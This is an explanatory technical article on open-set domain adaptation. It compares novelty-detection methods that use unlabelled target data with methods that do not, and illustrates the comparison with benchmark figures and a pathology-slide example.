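# Detecting new classes under domain shift: methods that see unlabelled target data against methods that do not

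## What is open-set domain adaptation, and how does it differ from novelty detection?

In open-set domain adaptation, a classifier is trained on labelled examples from a fixed list of classes and then used in a new setting. There, some inputs belong to a class that is not on the list, and the listed classes look different or appear in different proportions. The task is to classify inputs from the listed classes correctly and mark all others as new, using a collection of unlabelled inputs from the new setting. Novelty detection is the older and narrower task of deciding whether an input belongs to any of the training classes, and its methods usually use only the training data.

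A hospital might train a classifier to sort microscope slides of tissue into tumour types, using slides that its pathologists have labelled, and a hospital in another region might then adopt it. The second hospital may treat a tumour type that the first never recorded, and its slides of the familiar types also differ from the first hospital's. Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, mention slides of this sort as a case where both changes are common.

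An ordinary classifier cannot label a tumour as belonging to none of its listed types. It divides its confidence among those types and returns the highest, and deep networks are often very confident even on inputs from classes outside their training, as Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) note in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Adding a novelty detector helps only if it responds to new tumour types rather than to other differences between slides. It can miss the new tumour and file it under a familiar type, or flag a familiar tumour merely because the second hospital's slides look unusual. Wang and Sun, in *Open-set domain adaptation by deconfounding domain gaps*, argue that open-set domain adaptation methods often make the second mistake, so that their "unknown classes" reflect differences of style and context.

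### The target data as a mixture

The labelled data from the first hospital are the source data, and the data from the second are the target data. The classes present in the source are the known classes, numbered 1 to k. A class that appears only in the target is a novel class and takes the number k + 1. Chaudhari and colleagues write the target distribution as a mixture of two parts:

P_T(x, y) = (1 − α) · P_known,target(x, y) + α · P_novel(x)

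Here x is an input, y is its class, and α is the novel-class share, the fraction of target inputs that belong to the novel class. If α is 0.07, which is about the average in their experiments on photographs of scenes, then 1,000 target slides contain about 70 of the new tumour and 930 of the old ones. The learner receives the slides without labels and without the value of α.

The source data contain no examples of class k + 1, so the learner can only find out about the novel class by comparing the source and target data. If the known classes had the same distribution in both, any kind of slide over-represented in the target would indicate the novel class. If P_known,target can differ from the source distribution, the over-representation could also mean that a known tumour type has become more common or changed in appearance.

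The learner must produce a model that gives each input k + 1 scores, one per class. One possible novelty score is the score for class k + 1 minus the highest score among the known classes, and the model flags an input as novel when this difference exceeds a threshold. When there is only one known class, the problem reduces to positive-unlabelled (PU) learning, in which the learner has labelled examples of a single class and an unlabelled mixture of that class with something else. Much of the theory concerns this simple case.

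### How the known classes can shift

Statisticians distinguish shifts by what stays fixed. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule that links input to label, P(y | x), stays the same. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that is trained on pictures of dogs on grass and is then shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, where the right label is still "dog".

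Under label shift, the proportions of the classes change, but the appearance of each class, P(x | y), stays the same. For example, one disease becomes more common and another rarer, while the symptoms of each don't change. In *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) start from a diagnostic system facing this kind of shift and ask what happens when a new disease such as COVID-19 arrives.

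Chaudhari and colleagues use "background shift" to mean any change in the known classes that stays within the range of inputs the source data cover. The support of the known target distribution (the set of inputs that can occur under it) must lie inside the support of the source distribution. One of their image collections has "aquatic mammals" as a known class. If the source pictures are mostly dolphins with a few seals, and the target pictures are mostly seals with a few dolphins, the class has undergone a background shift. In their text data, the known classes are categories of product reviews, and the mix of positive and negative reviews changes between source and target.

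Label shift among the known classes always counts as background shift, since it only reweights classes that the source contains. Covariate shift counts only when the source covers the target's inputs from those classes. Slides with a stain that no source slide shows would fall outside the definition, and the shift from photographs to sketches that many researchers use to test their methods probably would too. Garg and colleagues observe that popular adaptation benchmarks lack this kind of overlap, and that the methods then rely on an intuitive notion of what counts as the same class in both domains.

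Many authors call the appearance of a new class a semantic shift. Yang and colleagues write "semantic (label) shift", so "label shift" in their survey covers new classes as well as changes in class proportions.

### Four neighbouring tasks

The table gives the usual form of each task. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection shares a row with novelty detection. It means flagging inputs that are unlike the training data, and in most benchmarks those inputs come from novel classes.

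| Task | Data the learner sees | Required output | What may change in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty or OOD detection | Source data | A flag: known or novel | A novel class appears |
| Open-set recognition | Labelled source data | One of the k known classes, or "unknown" | A novel class appears |
| Closed-set domain adaptation | Labelled source data and unlabelled target data | One of the k known classes | The known classes shift |
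| Open-set domain adaptation | Labelled source data and unlabelled target data | One of the k known classes, or "unknown" | A novel class appears and the known classes shift |

Yang and colleagues describe a standard exercise that shows how novelty detection differs from open-set recognition. A model trains on six of the ten handwritten digits. In novelty detection, it must then tell whether a test image shows one of those six or one of the other four. Open-set recognition also requires the model to identify which of the six it is. For classifiers, Yang and colleagues regard out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as the same problem as open-set recognition, because a useful detector must not reduce the classifier's accuracy on the known classes.

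Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection and open-set recognition differ more in how researchers test them than in how they are defined. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, point out that researchers test OOD detectors on images from entirely different datasets, and open-set recognition on held-out categories. A typical OOD test trains a network on CIFAR10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then shows it house numbers photographed from the street. Those images differ from the training data in both class and general appearance, so a detector can succeed by responding to appearance alone. In open-set domain adaptation, the known classes also change in appearance, so such a detector would flag them too.

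Papers use these task names inconsistently, especially on whether open-set recognition involves target data. Chaudhari and colleagues write that the learner in open-set recognition has unlabelled target data and can adapt its novelty score to the new class that appears there. Tamang and colleagues likewise list "Labeled ID and unlabeled OOD" as the data for the task, where ID stands for in-distribution. Most authors instead describe open-set recognition as a task in which the learner does not train on target data. Yang and colleagues place it among the tasks where training ends before testing begins, and Saito and Saenko, in *OVANet*, define it as handling known and unknown samples at test time after training on known samples only. Even Chaudhari and colleagues depart from their own definition when they cite the work of Vaze and colleagues as open-set recognition, since the method from that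 work that they later run as a baseline never uses target data. The table follows the majority usage, but checking what data a method used is safer than relying on the name of its task.

The meaning of "novelty detection" also varies. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) uses the term only when there is a single known class, while Yang and colleagues allow several. Outlier detection differs from all four tasks because it has no separate training stage. The analyst has all the observations at once and looks for those that differ from the majority.

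### Where the problem came from

Domain adaptation was an established field by 2017, but researchers tested its methods on the assumption that source and target contain exactly the same classes. Panareda Busto and Gall (2017), in *Open Set Domain Adaptation*, called this assumption unrealistic because usually only a small part of the images in a target collection belongs to the classes of interest. They combined domain adaptation with the idea of open sets from recognition research and coined the name "open set domain adaptation" for the resulting problem.

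Panareda Busto and Gall built the first test of open-set domain adaptation from the Office dataset, which shows 31 kinds of office object in three styles: product pictures from Amazon, photographs from a good camera and photographs from a webcam. The source and target shared ten classes. Another ten served as "unknown" in the source, and the remaining eleven as "unknown" in the target. When the target contained only the shared classes, a linear classifier trained on the source images reached 87.0% accuracy, averaged over the six source–target pairs. In the open-set version, its accuracy on the same target images fell to 65.6%, most likely because "unknown" had become a possible wrong answer. Panareda Busto and Gall's own method alternates between assigning target images to classes and mapping the source onto them. The accuracy of its outlier-rejecting version fell from 93.7% to 82.4%. New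 classes therefore make the old classes harder to recognise, in addition to causing errors on the new inputs.

That first version of the problem gave the learner some source images of unknown objects, but of different kinds from the unknown objects in the target. Saito, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018) removed these images in *Open Set Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, arguing that teaching the concept of "unknown" by example takes a large and varied collection that is expensive to gather. In their version, the source contains just the known classes, so the learner sees unknown objects only among the unlabelled target images. Garg and colleagues and Chaudhari and colleagues work with this version.

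Saito and colleagues also explained why existing adaptation methods do not carry over directly to the open-set setting. Those methods train a network until source and target inputs have the same distribution in its internal features. When the target contains a novel class, this matching also moves the novel inputs onto the known classes, which makes them hard to detect. Open-set adaptation does have an advantage over ordinary open-set recognition, where the learner has no unknown inputs in training and so cannot shape its features to reject them. In open-set adaptation, the unlabelled target images include some unknown inputs, though these are not marked as unknown.

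Both versions assume the developers know that a novel class may be present and that every known class still occurs. *Universal Domain Adaptation* (You, Long and colleagues, 2019) requires no such knowledge. The target may lack some source classes, add new ones, do both or do neither, and the same method must handle every case without being told which one holds. According to the review *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), this generality adds sources of error. Closed-set methods fail by forcing unseen classes into known categories. Open-set methods avoid this but depend heavily on the rejection threshold. Universal methods must also work out which classes the two collections share, and errors in grouping the inputs, guessing their labels and dividing up the classes compound one another. Some researchers, including Garg and colleagues, use "universal" and "open-set" domain adaptation interchangeably.

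For several years, researchers measured progress in open-set domain adaptation by scores on a few image benchmarks. Garg and colleagues objected in 2022 that most of this work was heuristic, because the right answers looked obvious to a human observer but no stated assumption guaranteed that the data determined them. They proposed a narrower problem, with a novel class and label shift but no change in how the known classes look, and worked out when it has a unique solution. Chaudhari and colleagues extended the question to background shift.

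### How much the learner may see

Methods for finding a novel class differ most in the data they use. The least demanding methods use only source data and fix the novelty score before the classifier receives any target input. Some change how the network is trained, and others compute a score from the outputs of a trained network. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call the first approach training-driven and the second post-hoc.

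Other methods also train on outliers, which are inputs from an unrelated collection that stand in for whatever novel class may appear. The best-known, Outlier Exposure, trains the network to spread its confidence evenly over all known classes when it receives such an input. These outliers are not target data, and how much they help depends on whether they happen to resemble the novel class or were chosen well enough to do so. Wang, Vaze and Han found that Outlier Exposure scored almost perfectly on small OOD benchmarks but struggled on large ones, and they attribute much of its success to how closely the training outliers resemble the test outliers.

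A method is non-adaptive if it is complete before any target data arrive, even if it uses outside outliers. Adaptive methods learn or adjust from unlabelled target data, which the learner can receive in two ways.

In open-set domain adaptation, the learner usually has a stored batch of target data. The second hospital collects slides for some weeks, and its engineers train on them together with the source data, making as many passes over both as they like. Often the model must classify the same target inputs it trained on. Saito and Saenko, for instance, train on source and target data together and evaluate on the target data. Such a procedure is called transductive. An inductive procedure must work on later inputs not used in training, which is closer to what a hospital needs from a system that stays in service. Chaudhari and colleagues set aside part of their target data to choose among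 candidate models, which gives some protection against a model that has merely memorised its batch.

The target data may instead arrive as a live stream. In test-time adaptation, the model updates itself batch by batch on the same inputs it is classifying. This avoids a waiting period, but the model must classify the first slides before it has learned anything from the new hospital, and a mistaken update can affect how it classifies later slides.

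Information about the target can also enter through a method's settings. Saito and Saenko criticise earlier adaptation methods for this. One appears to have chosen its rejection threshold using labelled target data, which the problem does not allow. Another sets the threshold at the average confidence, so it rejects about half of the target inputs whether or not they are novel. That works when the novel class makes up about half of the data. If only 70 of 1,000 slides are novel, rejecting 500 would wrongly flag at least 430 slides of known tumours.

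### How researchers score a detector

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen novel input has a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen known one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means performance no better than chance. It needs no threshold and does not depend on α.

That independence can make a detector look better than it is when novel inputs are rare. Suppose a detector flags 90% of the novel slides and 10% of the known ones. If half of 1,000 slides are novel, it raises 500 flags, of which 450 are correct. With only 70 novel slides, the same two rates produce 156 flags, of which 63 are correct. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, reflects this drop in precision, the fraction of flags that are correct. It averages precision over all thresholds, so chance level is about α instead of 0.5.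 Chaudhari and colleagues prefer it to AUROC for small novel classes. Yang and colleagues warn that AUPRC has two variants, one treating the normal inputs as the class to find and the other the abnormal inputs, and that their figures are not comparable.

FPR95 is the fraction of novel inputs that a detector accepts as known when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known inputs, so lower is better. It measures performance at only that threshold. A "false positive" here is a novel input that the detector accepts, whereas Chaudhari and colleagues use the term in their theory for a known input that the detector flags as novel.

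Unlike these three measures, the open-set classification rate (OSCR) accounts for whether the classifier names the known classes correctly. It plots the fraction of known inputs that the model both accepts and names correctly against the fraction of novel inputs that it wrongly accepts, at each threshold. The area under the curve summarises the trade-off. A system that perfectly separates new tumour types from known ones but confuses the known types with each other still gets a poor OSCR.

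Research on domain adaptation uses its own measures. Panareda Busto and Gall averaged accuracy over eleven equally weighted classes, the ten shared ones and "unknown". A model that never labelled an input "unknown" could score up to 91% by this measure. Later work therefore often reports the H-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on the known classes and accuracy on the unknown ones, which is high only if both are. Saito and Saenko use the H-score but acknowledge that it gives the unknown class too much weight when few inputs belong to it.

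Researchers compare adaptive and non-adaptive methods directly because both produce a novelty score for the same target inputs. A difference in AUROC or AUPRC therefore indicates how much the unlabelled target data helped. This matters to the hospital, which must decide whether to collect slides and retrain or rely on a detector finished before the move.

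## How do methods that never see target data spot a new class, and why does shift mislead them?

A detector built without target data has no information about the novel class, so it can only measure how badly an input fits the known classes. Common scores differ mainly in where in the network they measure this fit.

### Scores from the output layer

An image classifier of the usual kind converts an input x into a list of numbers in its last hidden layer, the feature vector a. It then computes one number for each known class, the logit l_c = w_c · a + b_c, where w_c and b_c are weights learned for class c. The softmax function converts the logits into k positive numbers that add up to 1:

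p_c = exp(l_c) / (exp(l_1) + … + exp(l_k))

The classifier predicts the class with the largest p_c. The oldest of these novelty scores, maximum softmax probability (MSP), reuses that largest value as a measure of familiarity. Reversed so that a higher number means a more novel input, it is

novelty = 1 − max_c p_c

A slide with class probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 gets a score of 0.02, and a slide with 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 gets 0.60.

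Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The logits 9, 4 and 3 give a top probability of 0.99, and so do 3, −2 and −3, although the first input has a much larger top logit. The maximum logit score keeps that difference:

novelty = −max_c l_c

The two inputs now score −9 and −3, so the second counts as more novel. The energy score, which uses the logarithm of the sum of exp(l_c) over all classes, behaves much like the maximum logit.

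Since a logit contains the product w_c · a, it tends to grow with the length of the feature vector. Wang and colleagues found longer feature vectors for known images than for novel ones, in a network trained on CIFAR10 and in one trained on bird species. They suggest this is why the maximum logit usually beats MSP. In their small-scale tests, using the maximum logit instead of MSP raised average AUROC modestly, from 0.934 to 0.944 on six out-of-distribution collections and from 0.889 to 0.903 on four open-set tests.

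The pattern may not hold for every network. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, sorted each image's feature values by size and compared the averages. The largest values were weaker for outliers than for known images in a CIFAR10 network, but stronger in ResNet-50, a standard network trained on the 1,000 photo classes of ImageNet.

### Distances to centres, anchors and reciprocal points

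The Mahalanobis score works with the features directly. After training, the developer passes the source data through the network once more and computes the mean feature vector μ_c of each class, together with a single covariance matrix Σ that describes how features spread around their class means. The score of a new input is its squared distance to the nearest mean, measured in units of that spread:

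novelty = min_c (a − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ_c)

Suppose a slide lies 2 units from the nearest class mean. If the features typically vary by 2 units in that direction, the slide scores 1, which is unremarkable. If they typically vary by half a unit, it scores 16.

The original Mahalanobis method computes these distances at several layers and combines them using weights fitted on example outliers. In *Expecting The Unexpected*, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues avoid needing outliers by using the last layer alone or an equal average of all layers. The score's performance depends heavily on the network. On novel classes with ResNet-50, Guglielmo and Masana report an average AUROC of 0.667 for Mahalanobis and 0.843 for the maximum logit.

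MSP, maximum logit and Mahalanobis all take a trained classifier as given. Class anchor clustering (CAC) changes the training so that distances become more informative. It assigns each class a fixed anchor in the space of logits. With three classes, the anchors might be (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10). If d_c is the distance from an input's logits to anchor c, the training loss for an example of class y is

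log(1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(d_y − d_j)) + λ · d_y

The first term is small when the example is closer to its own anchor than to any other. The second, weighted by λ, pulls the example towards its own anchor, so each class forms a tight cluster. To score novelty, CAC multiplies each distance d_c by one minus a softmax of the negative distances and takes the smallest product. An input scores low only if it is close to one anchor and clearly farther from the rest, so a slide halfway between two tumour types scores high.

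Adversarial reciprocal points learning (ARPL) reverses the idea of a class centre. For each class c it learns a reciprocal point r_c, which represents everything that is not class c, and it trains the network to place examples of class c far from r_c. With δ for the distance, which in ARPL combines ordinary distance and angle,

p_c = exp(δ(a, r_c)) / Σ_j exp(δ(a, r_j)), and novelty = −max_c δ(a, r_c)

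Another term in the loss limits how far the known classes can move from their reciprocal points. The known classes then settle around the edge of a bounded region, and unfamiliar inputs tend to fall in the middle, close to all the reciprocal points. An extended version also trains on generated images designed to be confusing.

Wang and colleagues compared this extended version of ARPL with an ordinary classifier, using the maximum logit for both. ARPL had a higher average AUROC on the four small open-set tests (0.923 against 0.903), but the ordinary classifier did better on larger datasets (0.841 against 0.821). The direct comparison with adaptive methods uses both CAC and ARPL as baselines.

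### Good classifiers as good detectors

In 2022, Vaze and colleagues reported that a classifier's accuracy on its known classes largely predicts how well it detects new ones. They trained an ordinary classifier for longer and with more varied images, then scored inputs by the maximum logit. It detected new classes about as well as specialised open-set methods. A plausible reason is that a network can only separate similar classes by learning the features that distinguish each one. An image of a new class lacks many of these features, so none of its logits is large.

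More accurate classifiers tend to detect new classes better, but not always. Wang and colleagues found a positive relation between accuracy and detection on small datasets and an inverse relation on large ones. Guglielmo and Masana's results for the energy score on five ImageNet networks also show an inverse relation. AUROC fell with each increase in accuracy, from 0.84 for ResNet-50 (76% accuracy) to 0.59 for ConvNeXt-Base (84%). The networks also differ in design and training, so the comparison doesn't show that higher accuracy itself worsens detection.

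Wang and colleagues trained a CIFAR10 classifier with Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. Accuracy rose slightly, from 95.45% to 95.81%, but the average AUROC of the maximum logit on the out-of-distribution tests fell from 0.944 to 0.866. Mixup trains the network to divide its confidence between two classes, which seems to reduce the largest logits for known images too. This suggests that higher accuracy helps a detector when it comes from better features, but that some ways of raising accuracy also damage the signal the detector uses.

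All these scores are computed from the classifier's evidence for its known classes, so detection depends on robustness, the ability to classify shifted inputs correctly. An input that the classifier handles badly tends to get a high novelty score, whatever its class. Guille-Escuret and colleagues fitted their own detector only to photographs that the network had classified correctly, because misclassified photographs can have atypical scores even when they come from the training distribution.

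Suppose the second hospital uses a different stain, and it hides the features the network uses to recognise a familiar tumour. The network then labels that tumour less accurately and gives slides of it higher novelty scores. If the network instead relies on features that look the same under both stains, it will probably still label the tumour correctly and give those slides low novelty scores.

### Why a shifted known input looks new

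A high score means that an input is unfamiliar, which can be because of its class or its style. This fits Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis, cited by Wang and colleagues: networks respond to new objects mainly through the absence of activity that known objects would produce. A pencil sketch of a dog may fail to produce that activity, just as a photograph of an unknown animal does.

Wang and colleagues measured both effects with the maximum logit of the same ResNet-50 network. They tested how well this score separated ordinary ImageNet photographs from ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renderings of ImageNet classes, and from photographs of classes that ImageNet-1K lacks. AUROC was 0.867 for the renderings, 0.803 for an easy set of new classes and 0.751 for a hard set. The score therefore detected familiar classes in an unfamiliar style more reliably than it detected new classes.

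The layer at which a detector measures also matters. In a CIFAR10 network, Wang and colleagues found that images from held-out CIFAR10 classes produced almost the same activity as images from known classes in the early layers and differed only in later ones. Photographs of house numbers already differed clearly in the early layers, and sometimes became more similar to the known classes in later layers.

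An example shows how shift affects a detector with a fixed threshold. Suppose the novelty scores of known inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and those of novel inputs follow N(3,1). A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of the known inputs and 91% of the novel ones, and AUROC is 0.98. If a shift moves the known scores to N(1,1), the same threshold flags 26% of the known inputs, five times as many as before, but AUROC falls only to 0.92.

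Precision falls much further. Take 1,000 slides with α = 0.05, so that 50 show the new tumour:

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Novel slides flagged | 46 | 46 |
| Known slides flagged | 48 | 247 |
| Precision of the flags | 49% | 16% |
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.92 |

A pathologist who checks every flagged slide would at first find a new tumour in about half of them, and later in fewer than one in six.

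The example keeps the novel scores unchanged, but the new tumours also come from the second hospital and carry its stain. If the shift raises their scores by the same amount, to N(4,1), AUROC stays at 0.98 because the distance between the two distributions hasn't changed. Reporting only AUROC would hide the fact that the detector still flags 26% of the known slides and that its precision is 17%. Raising the threshold would remove the extra false alarms, but choosing the new value requires information about the target scores.

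### Tests that include shifted known classes

Standard benchmarks don't reveal this failure because their known test images resemble the training images. A "full-spectrum" test keeps the same novel images but adds shifted images of known classes to the set that the detector should accept. OpenOOD, a widely used public benchmark for comparing detectors, provides three shifted versions of ImageNet for this test. ImageNet-V2 is a new collection of photographs gathered by much the same procedure as the original, ImageNet-C adds blur, noise, weather effects and other corruptions, and ImageNet-R contains artistic renderings.

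Guglielmo and Masana report ImageNet results for both designs, averaged over five collections of novel images. AUROC fell from 0.816 in the standard test to 0.677 in the full-spectrum test for MSP, from 0.843 to 0.673 for the maximum logit, and from 0.667 to 0.586 for Mahalanobis. ASH, which deletes or rescales much of the last hidden layer's activity before scoring, had the best full-spectrum result at 0.763, down from 0.897 in the standard test.

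The maximum logit lost its advantage over MSP in the full-spectrum test. A likely reason is that the size of the logits, which helps it find new classes, also changes with style. In the measurements by Wang and colleagues, MSP separated artistic renderings from ordinary photographs with an AUROC of 0.805, against 0.867 for the maximum logit. Lower is better here because the detector should accept the renderings.

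Detection degraded most for new classes close to the known ones, such as those in the SSB-hard collection. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, the full-spectrum AUROC for SSB-hard was 0.509 with MSP and 0.482 with the maximum logit, so both methods were close to chance at telling the new classes from a mixture of ordinary and shifted images of known classes.

### Tests that include many kinds of shift

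BROAD, the benchmark that Guille-Escuret and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the opposite rule for shifted images. The detector should flag them, because any unusual input could cause an error that a person ought to check. BROAD combines twelve collections that depart from ImageNet in five ways:

- novel classes, in three collections
- adversarial attacks, which are small pixel changes computed to make a classifier err, made with two methods
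- synthetic images of known classes, from two image generators
- corruptions (blur, noise, snow and brightness), each at the highest severity
- photographs that contain two known classes at once, so that no single label is right

The table gives AUROC for three scores on ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), a newer network design. The Mahalanobis score here uses only the last layer.

| Kind of shift | MSP, ResNet-50 | MSP, ViT | Max. logit, ResNet-50 | Max. logit, ViT | Mahalanobis, ResNet-50 | Mahalanobis, ViT |
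|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel classes | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Adversarial attacks | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Synthetic images | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Corruptions | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Two known classes | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.63 |

With ResNet-50, all three scores detected corrupted images of known classes better than novel classes. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ResNet-50, since one of the three novel collections, ImageNet-O, consists of images chosen because a ResNet-50 misidentified them as known classes. With the vision transformer, the scores detected novel classes better, although they still reached 0.79 to 0.84 on corrupted images. No score did well on every kind of shift, and with ResNet-50 the Mahalanobis score did worse than chance on two-class photographs.

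Guille-Escuret and colleagues responded by fitting a statistical model to several existing scores, so that it flags unusual combinations of them. Compared with the best single score, this raised the average AUROC over the five kinds of shift from 0.776 to 0.844 on the vision transformer and from 0.719 to 0.739 on ResNet-50. The added sensitivity is useful if the aim is to catch anything unusual, but it is a fault in open-set domain adaptation.

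Wang and colleagues propose a compromise called outlier-aware accuracy. It counts a shifted image as correct if the system accepts and correctly classifies it, or flags it when it would have misclassified it. A correct flag therefore doesn't necessarily indicate a new class. The measure suits a hospital where a pathologist reviews every flagged slide. Averaged over thresholds, MSP and the maximum logit scored almost the same on an ordinary classifier, at 0.661 and 0.658.

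### Why small shifts barely change the scores

Other experiments from 2026 seem to contradict all this. In *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026) applied 14 existing novelty scores to a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, to test whether they could detect shifted images of known classes. The scores mostly failed when the shift was small. Most had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.59 on ImageNet-V2 and on GenImage, a collection of ImageNet classes redrawn by image generators. Large shifts were easier to detect, and Mahalanobis and two other feature-based scores reached 0.86 to 0.87 on the artistic renderings.

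*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found the same split with ResNet-50. It tested 21 scores on eight shifted collections, including several from BROAD. No score exceeded an AUROC of 0.59 on ImageNet-V2, whereas the best reached 0.88 on the renderings and on the corruptions. On pictures from BigGAN, one of BROAD's two generators, MSP and the maximum logit had an AUROC of about 0.42, so these images usually scored as more familiar than real photographs.

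The two sets of findings agree once the size of the shift is taken into account. In the worked example, known scores moved by one standard deviation, which would give an AUROC of 0.76 between the shifted and unshifted known inputs. Most scores achieved close to that on corrupted images in the tests by Gabetni and colleagues, so the example's shift is realistic in size. Under the same normal distributions, an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.59 corresponds to a move of only 0.14 to 0.32 standard deviations. False alarms would then rise from 5% to between 7% and 9%, and precision would fall from 49% to between 42% and 34%. With an AUROC of 0.86 or 0.87, as on the renderings, false alarms would reach 45% or more. These conversions are rough because real scores don't follow normal curves exactly.

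Full-spectrum results are poor because the images a detector should accept include corrupted images and renderings as well as the mildly shifted ImageNet-V2. In tests by Mondal and colleagues, the maximum logit separated corrupted images from ordinary photographs with an AUROC of 0.82, renderings with 0.87, and ImageNet-V2 with only 0.59. The corrupted images and renderings therefore probably cause most of the confusion with novel classes.

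Small shifts do leave traces in the images. DisCoPatch, a detector trained with examples of shifted images, reached 0.906 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.929 on GenImage in the comparison by Gabetni and colleagues. They suggest that the last layers of a classifier discard these traces because the class labels don't depend on them. To test this, they measured how well 10,000 ordinary images separated from 10,000 shifted ones at each layer of the vision transformer, and found the best separation in the middle layers. A score computed near the output therefore benefits from the same insensitivity to style that helps the classifier, at least until the shift becomes too large for the network to handle.

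It is hard to predict how much a shift will affect a network. On the artistic renderings, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.87 with ResNet-50 in tests by Mondal and colleagues, but 0.75 with the vision transformer in tests by Gabetni and colleagues. Mahalanobis showed the opposite pattern, with 0.70 for ResNet-50 and 0.86 for the vision transformer. A developer who has only source data can measure the false-alarm rate on the first hospital's slides, but cannot tell from them whether the rate at the second hospital will be 7% or 45%.

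## What do unlabelled target data add when the known classes have not shifted?

A batch of unlabelled slides from the second hospital contains unidentified examples of the new tumour. To see how much the batch helps by itself, suppose for now that the known tumours look the same at both hospitals and occur in the same proportions, so that P_known,target equals the source distribution P_S.

Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) worked out the theory of the case where the known classes have not shifted in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*. They sought a detector that misses as few novel inputs as possible while flagging at most a chosen fraction of the known ones as novel.

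### Telling target from source

Blanchard and colleagues' solution is to train a domain discriminator, a classifier that tries to tell source inputs from target inputs. This looks like the wrong task, because most target inputs belong to known classes and nothing distinguishes them from source inputs. It works because of how the target is composed. Without shift,

P_T(x) = (1 − α) · P_S(x) + α · P_novel(x)

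and dividing both sides by P_S(x) gives

P_T(x) / P_S(x) = (1 − α) + α · P_novel(x) / P_S(x)

Since α is a constant above zero, P_T/P_S rises exactly when P_novel/P_S rises. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the best detector at any false-alarm rate flags the inputs with the highest P_novel/P_S. Ranking inputs by P_T/P_S therefore gives the same detector. The learner needs no labelled novel inputs and doesn't need to know the value of α.

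Suppose slides fall into three groups by appearance, A, B and N. The new tumour makes up 5% of the target slides, all of them in group N, which also contains 2% of the source slides. Group N's share of the target is then 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.069. The last column gives the output of an ideal discriminator trained on equal numbers of source and target slides, which is r / (1 + r), where r is a group's target share divided by its source share.

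| Group | Source share | Target share | Ratio P_T/P_S | Discriminator's probability of "target" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 0.836 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| N | 0.02 | 0.069 | 3.45 | 0.78 |

Group N stands out. Flagging it in a batch of 1,000 slides marks 69 slides, 50 of them correctly. Inferring a new class from this group is valid only because the known classes have not shifted.

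A detector without target data might also have found the new tumour in this example, because N is the rarest group in the source. Blanchard and colleagues point out that flagging rare inputs is optimal only if novel inputs are spread evenly over the range of the known ones. If the new tumour looked like group B instead, the ratios for A, B and N would be 0.95, 1.45 and 0.95. A detector that looks for rarity would still flag N first, where there would be no new tumours, while the discriminator would flag B. Its flags would be less precise, with 50 of the 145 slides in B showing the new tumour, because each of those 50 would look like an ordinary B slide and only the excess of slides in B would reveal that something new is present.

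### How many novel inputs the batch needs

The discriminator's mistakes matter more when the novel class is rare. Blanchard and colleagues show that, at a fixed false-alarm rate, an excess error in separating source from target becomes an error 1/α times as large in detecting the novel class, where α is that class's share of the target data. With α = 0.05, a discriminator that leaves an extra 1% of all target inputs unflagged misses an extra 20% of the novel ones. With α = 0, source and target have the same distribution, so the discriminator can do no better than chance.

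They tested this on 18 small benchmark datasets, treating one class as known and the other as novel. Both detectors used kernel density estimates, which measure how many examples lie near a given point. One flagged inputs where the source density was low, and the other flagged inputs where the ratio of target to source density was high. The table gives AUROC for four of the datasets.

| Dataset (number of features) | Source only | With batch, α = 0.5 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.1 | α = 0 |
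|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splice (60) | 0.415 | 0.935 | 0.702 | 0.630 | 0.523 |
| Waveform (21) | 0.761 | 0.958 | 0.839 | 0.801 | 0.487 |
| Heart (13) | 0.793 | 0.854 | 0.690 | 0.593 | 0.506 |
| Banana (2) | 0.924 | 0.939 | 0.915 | 0.891 | 0.540 |

Over all 18 datasets, the method that used the batch ranked well ahead at α = 0.5 and well behind at α = 0. At 0.2 and 0.1 it ranked somewhat behind, but the differences were not statistically significant. The gains were largest on data with many features, where novel inputs are least likely to be spread evenly. Some of the losses probably come from small batches, since the smallest datasets had fewer than ten novel inputs at α = 0.1. The number of novel inputs therefore matters as well as their share.

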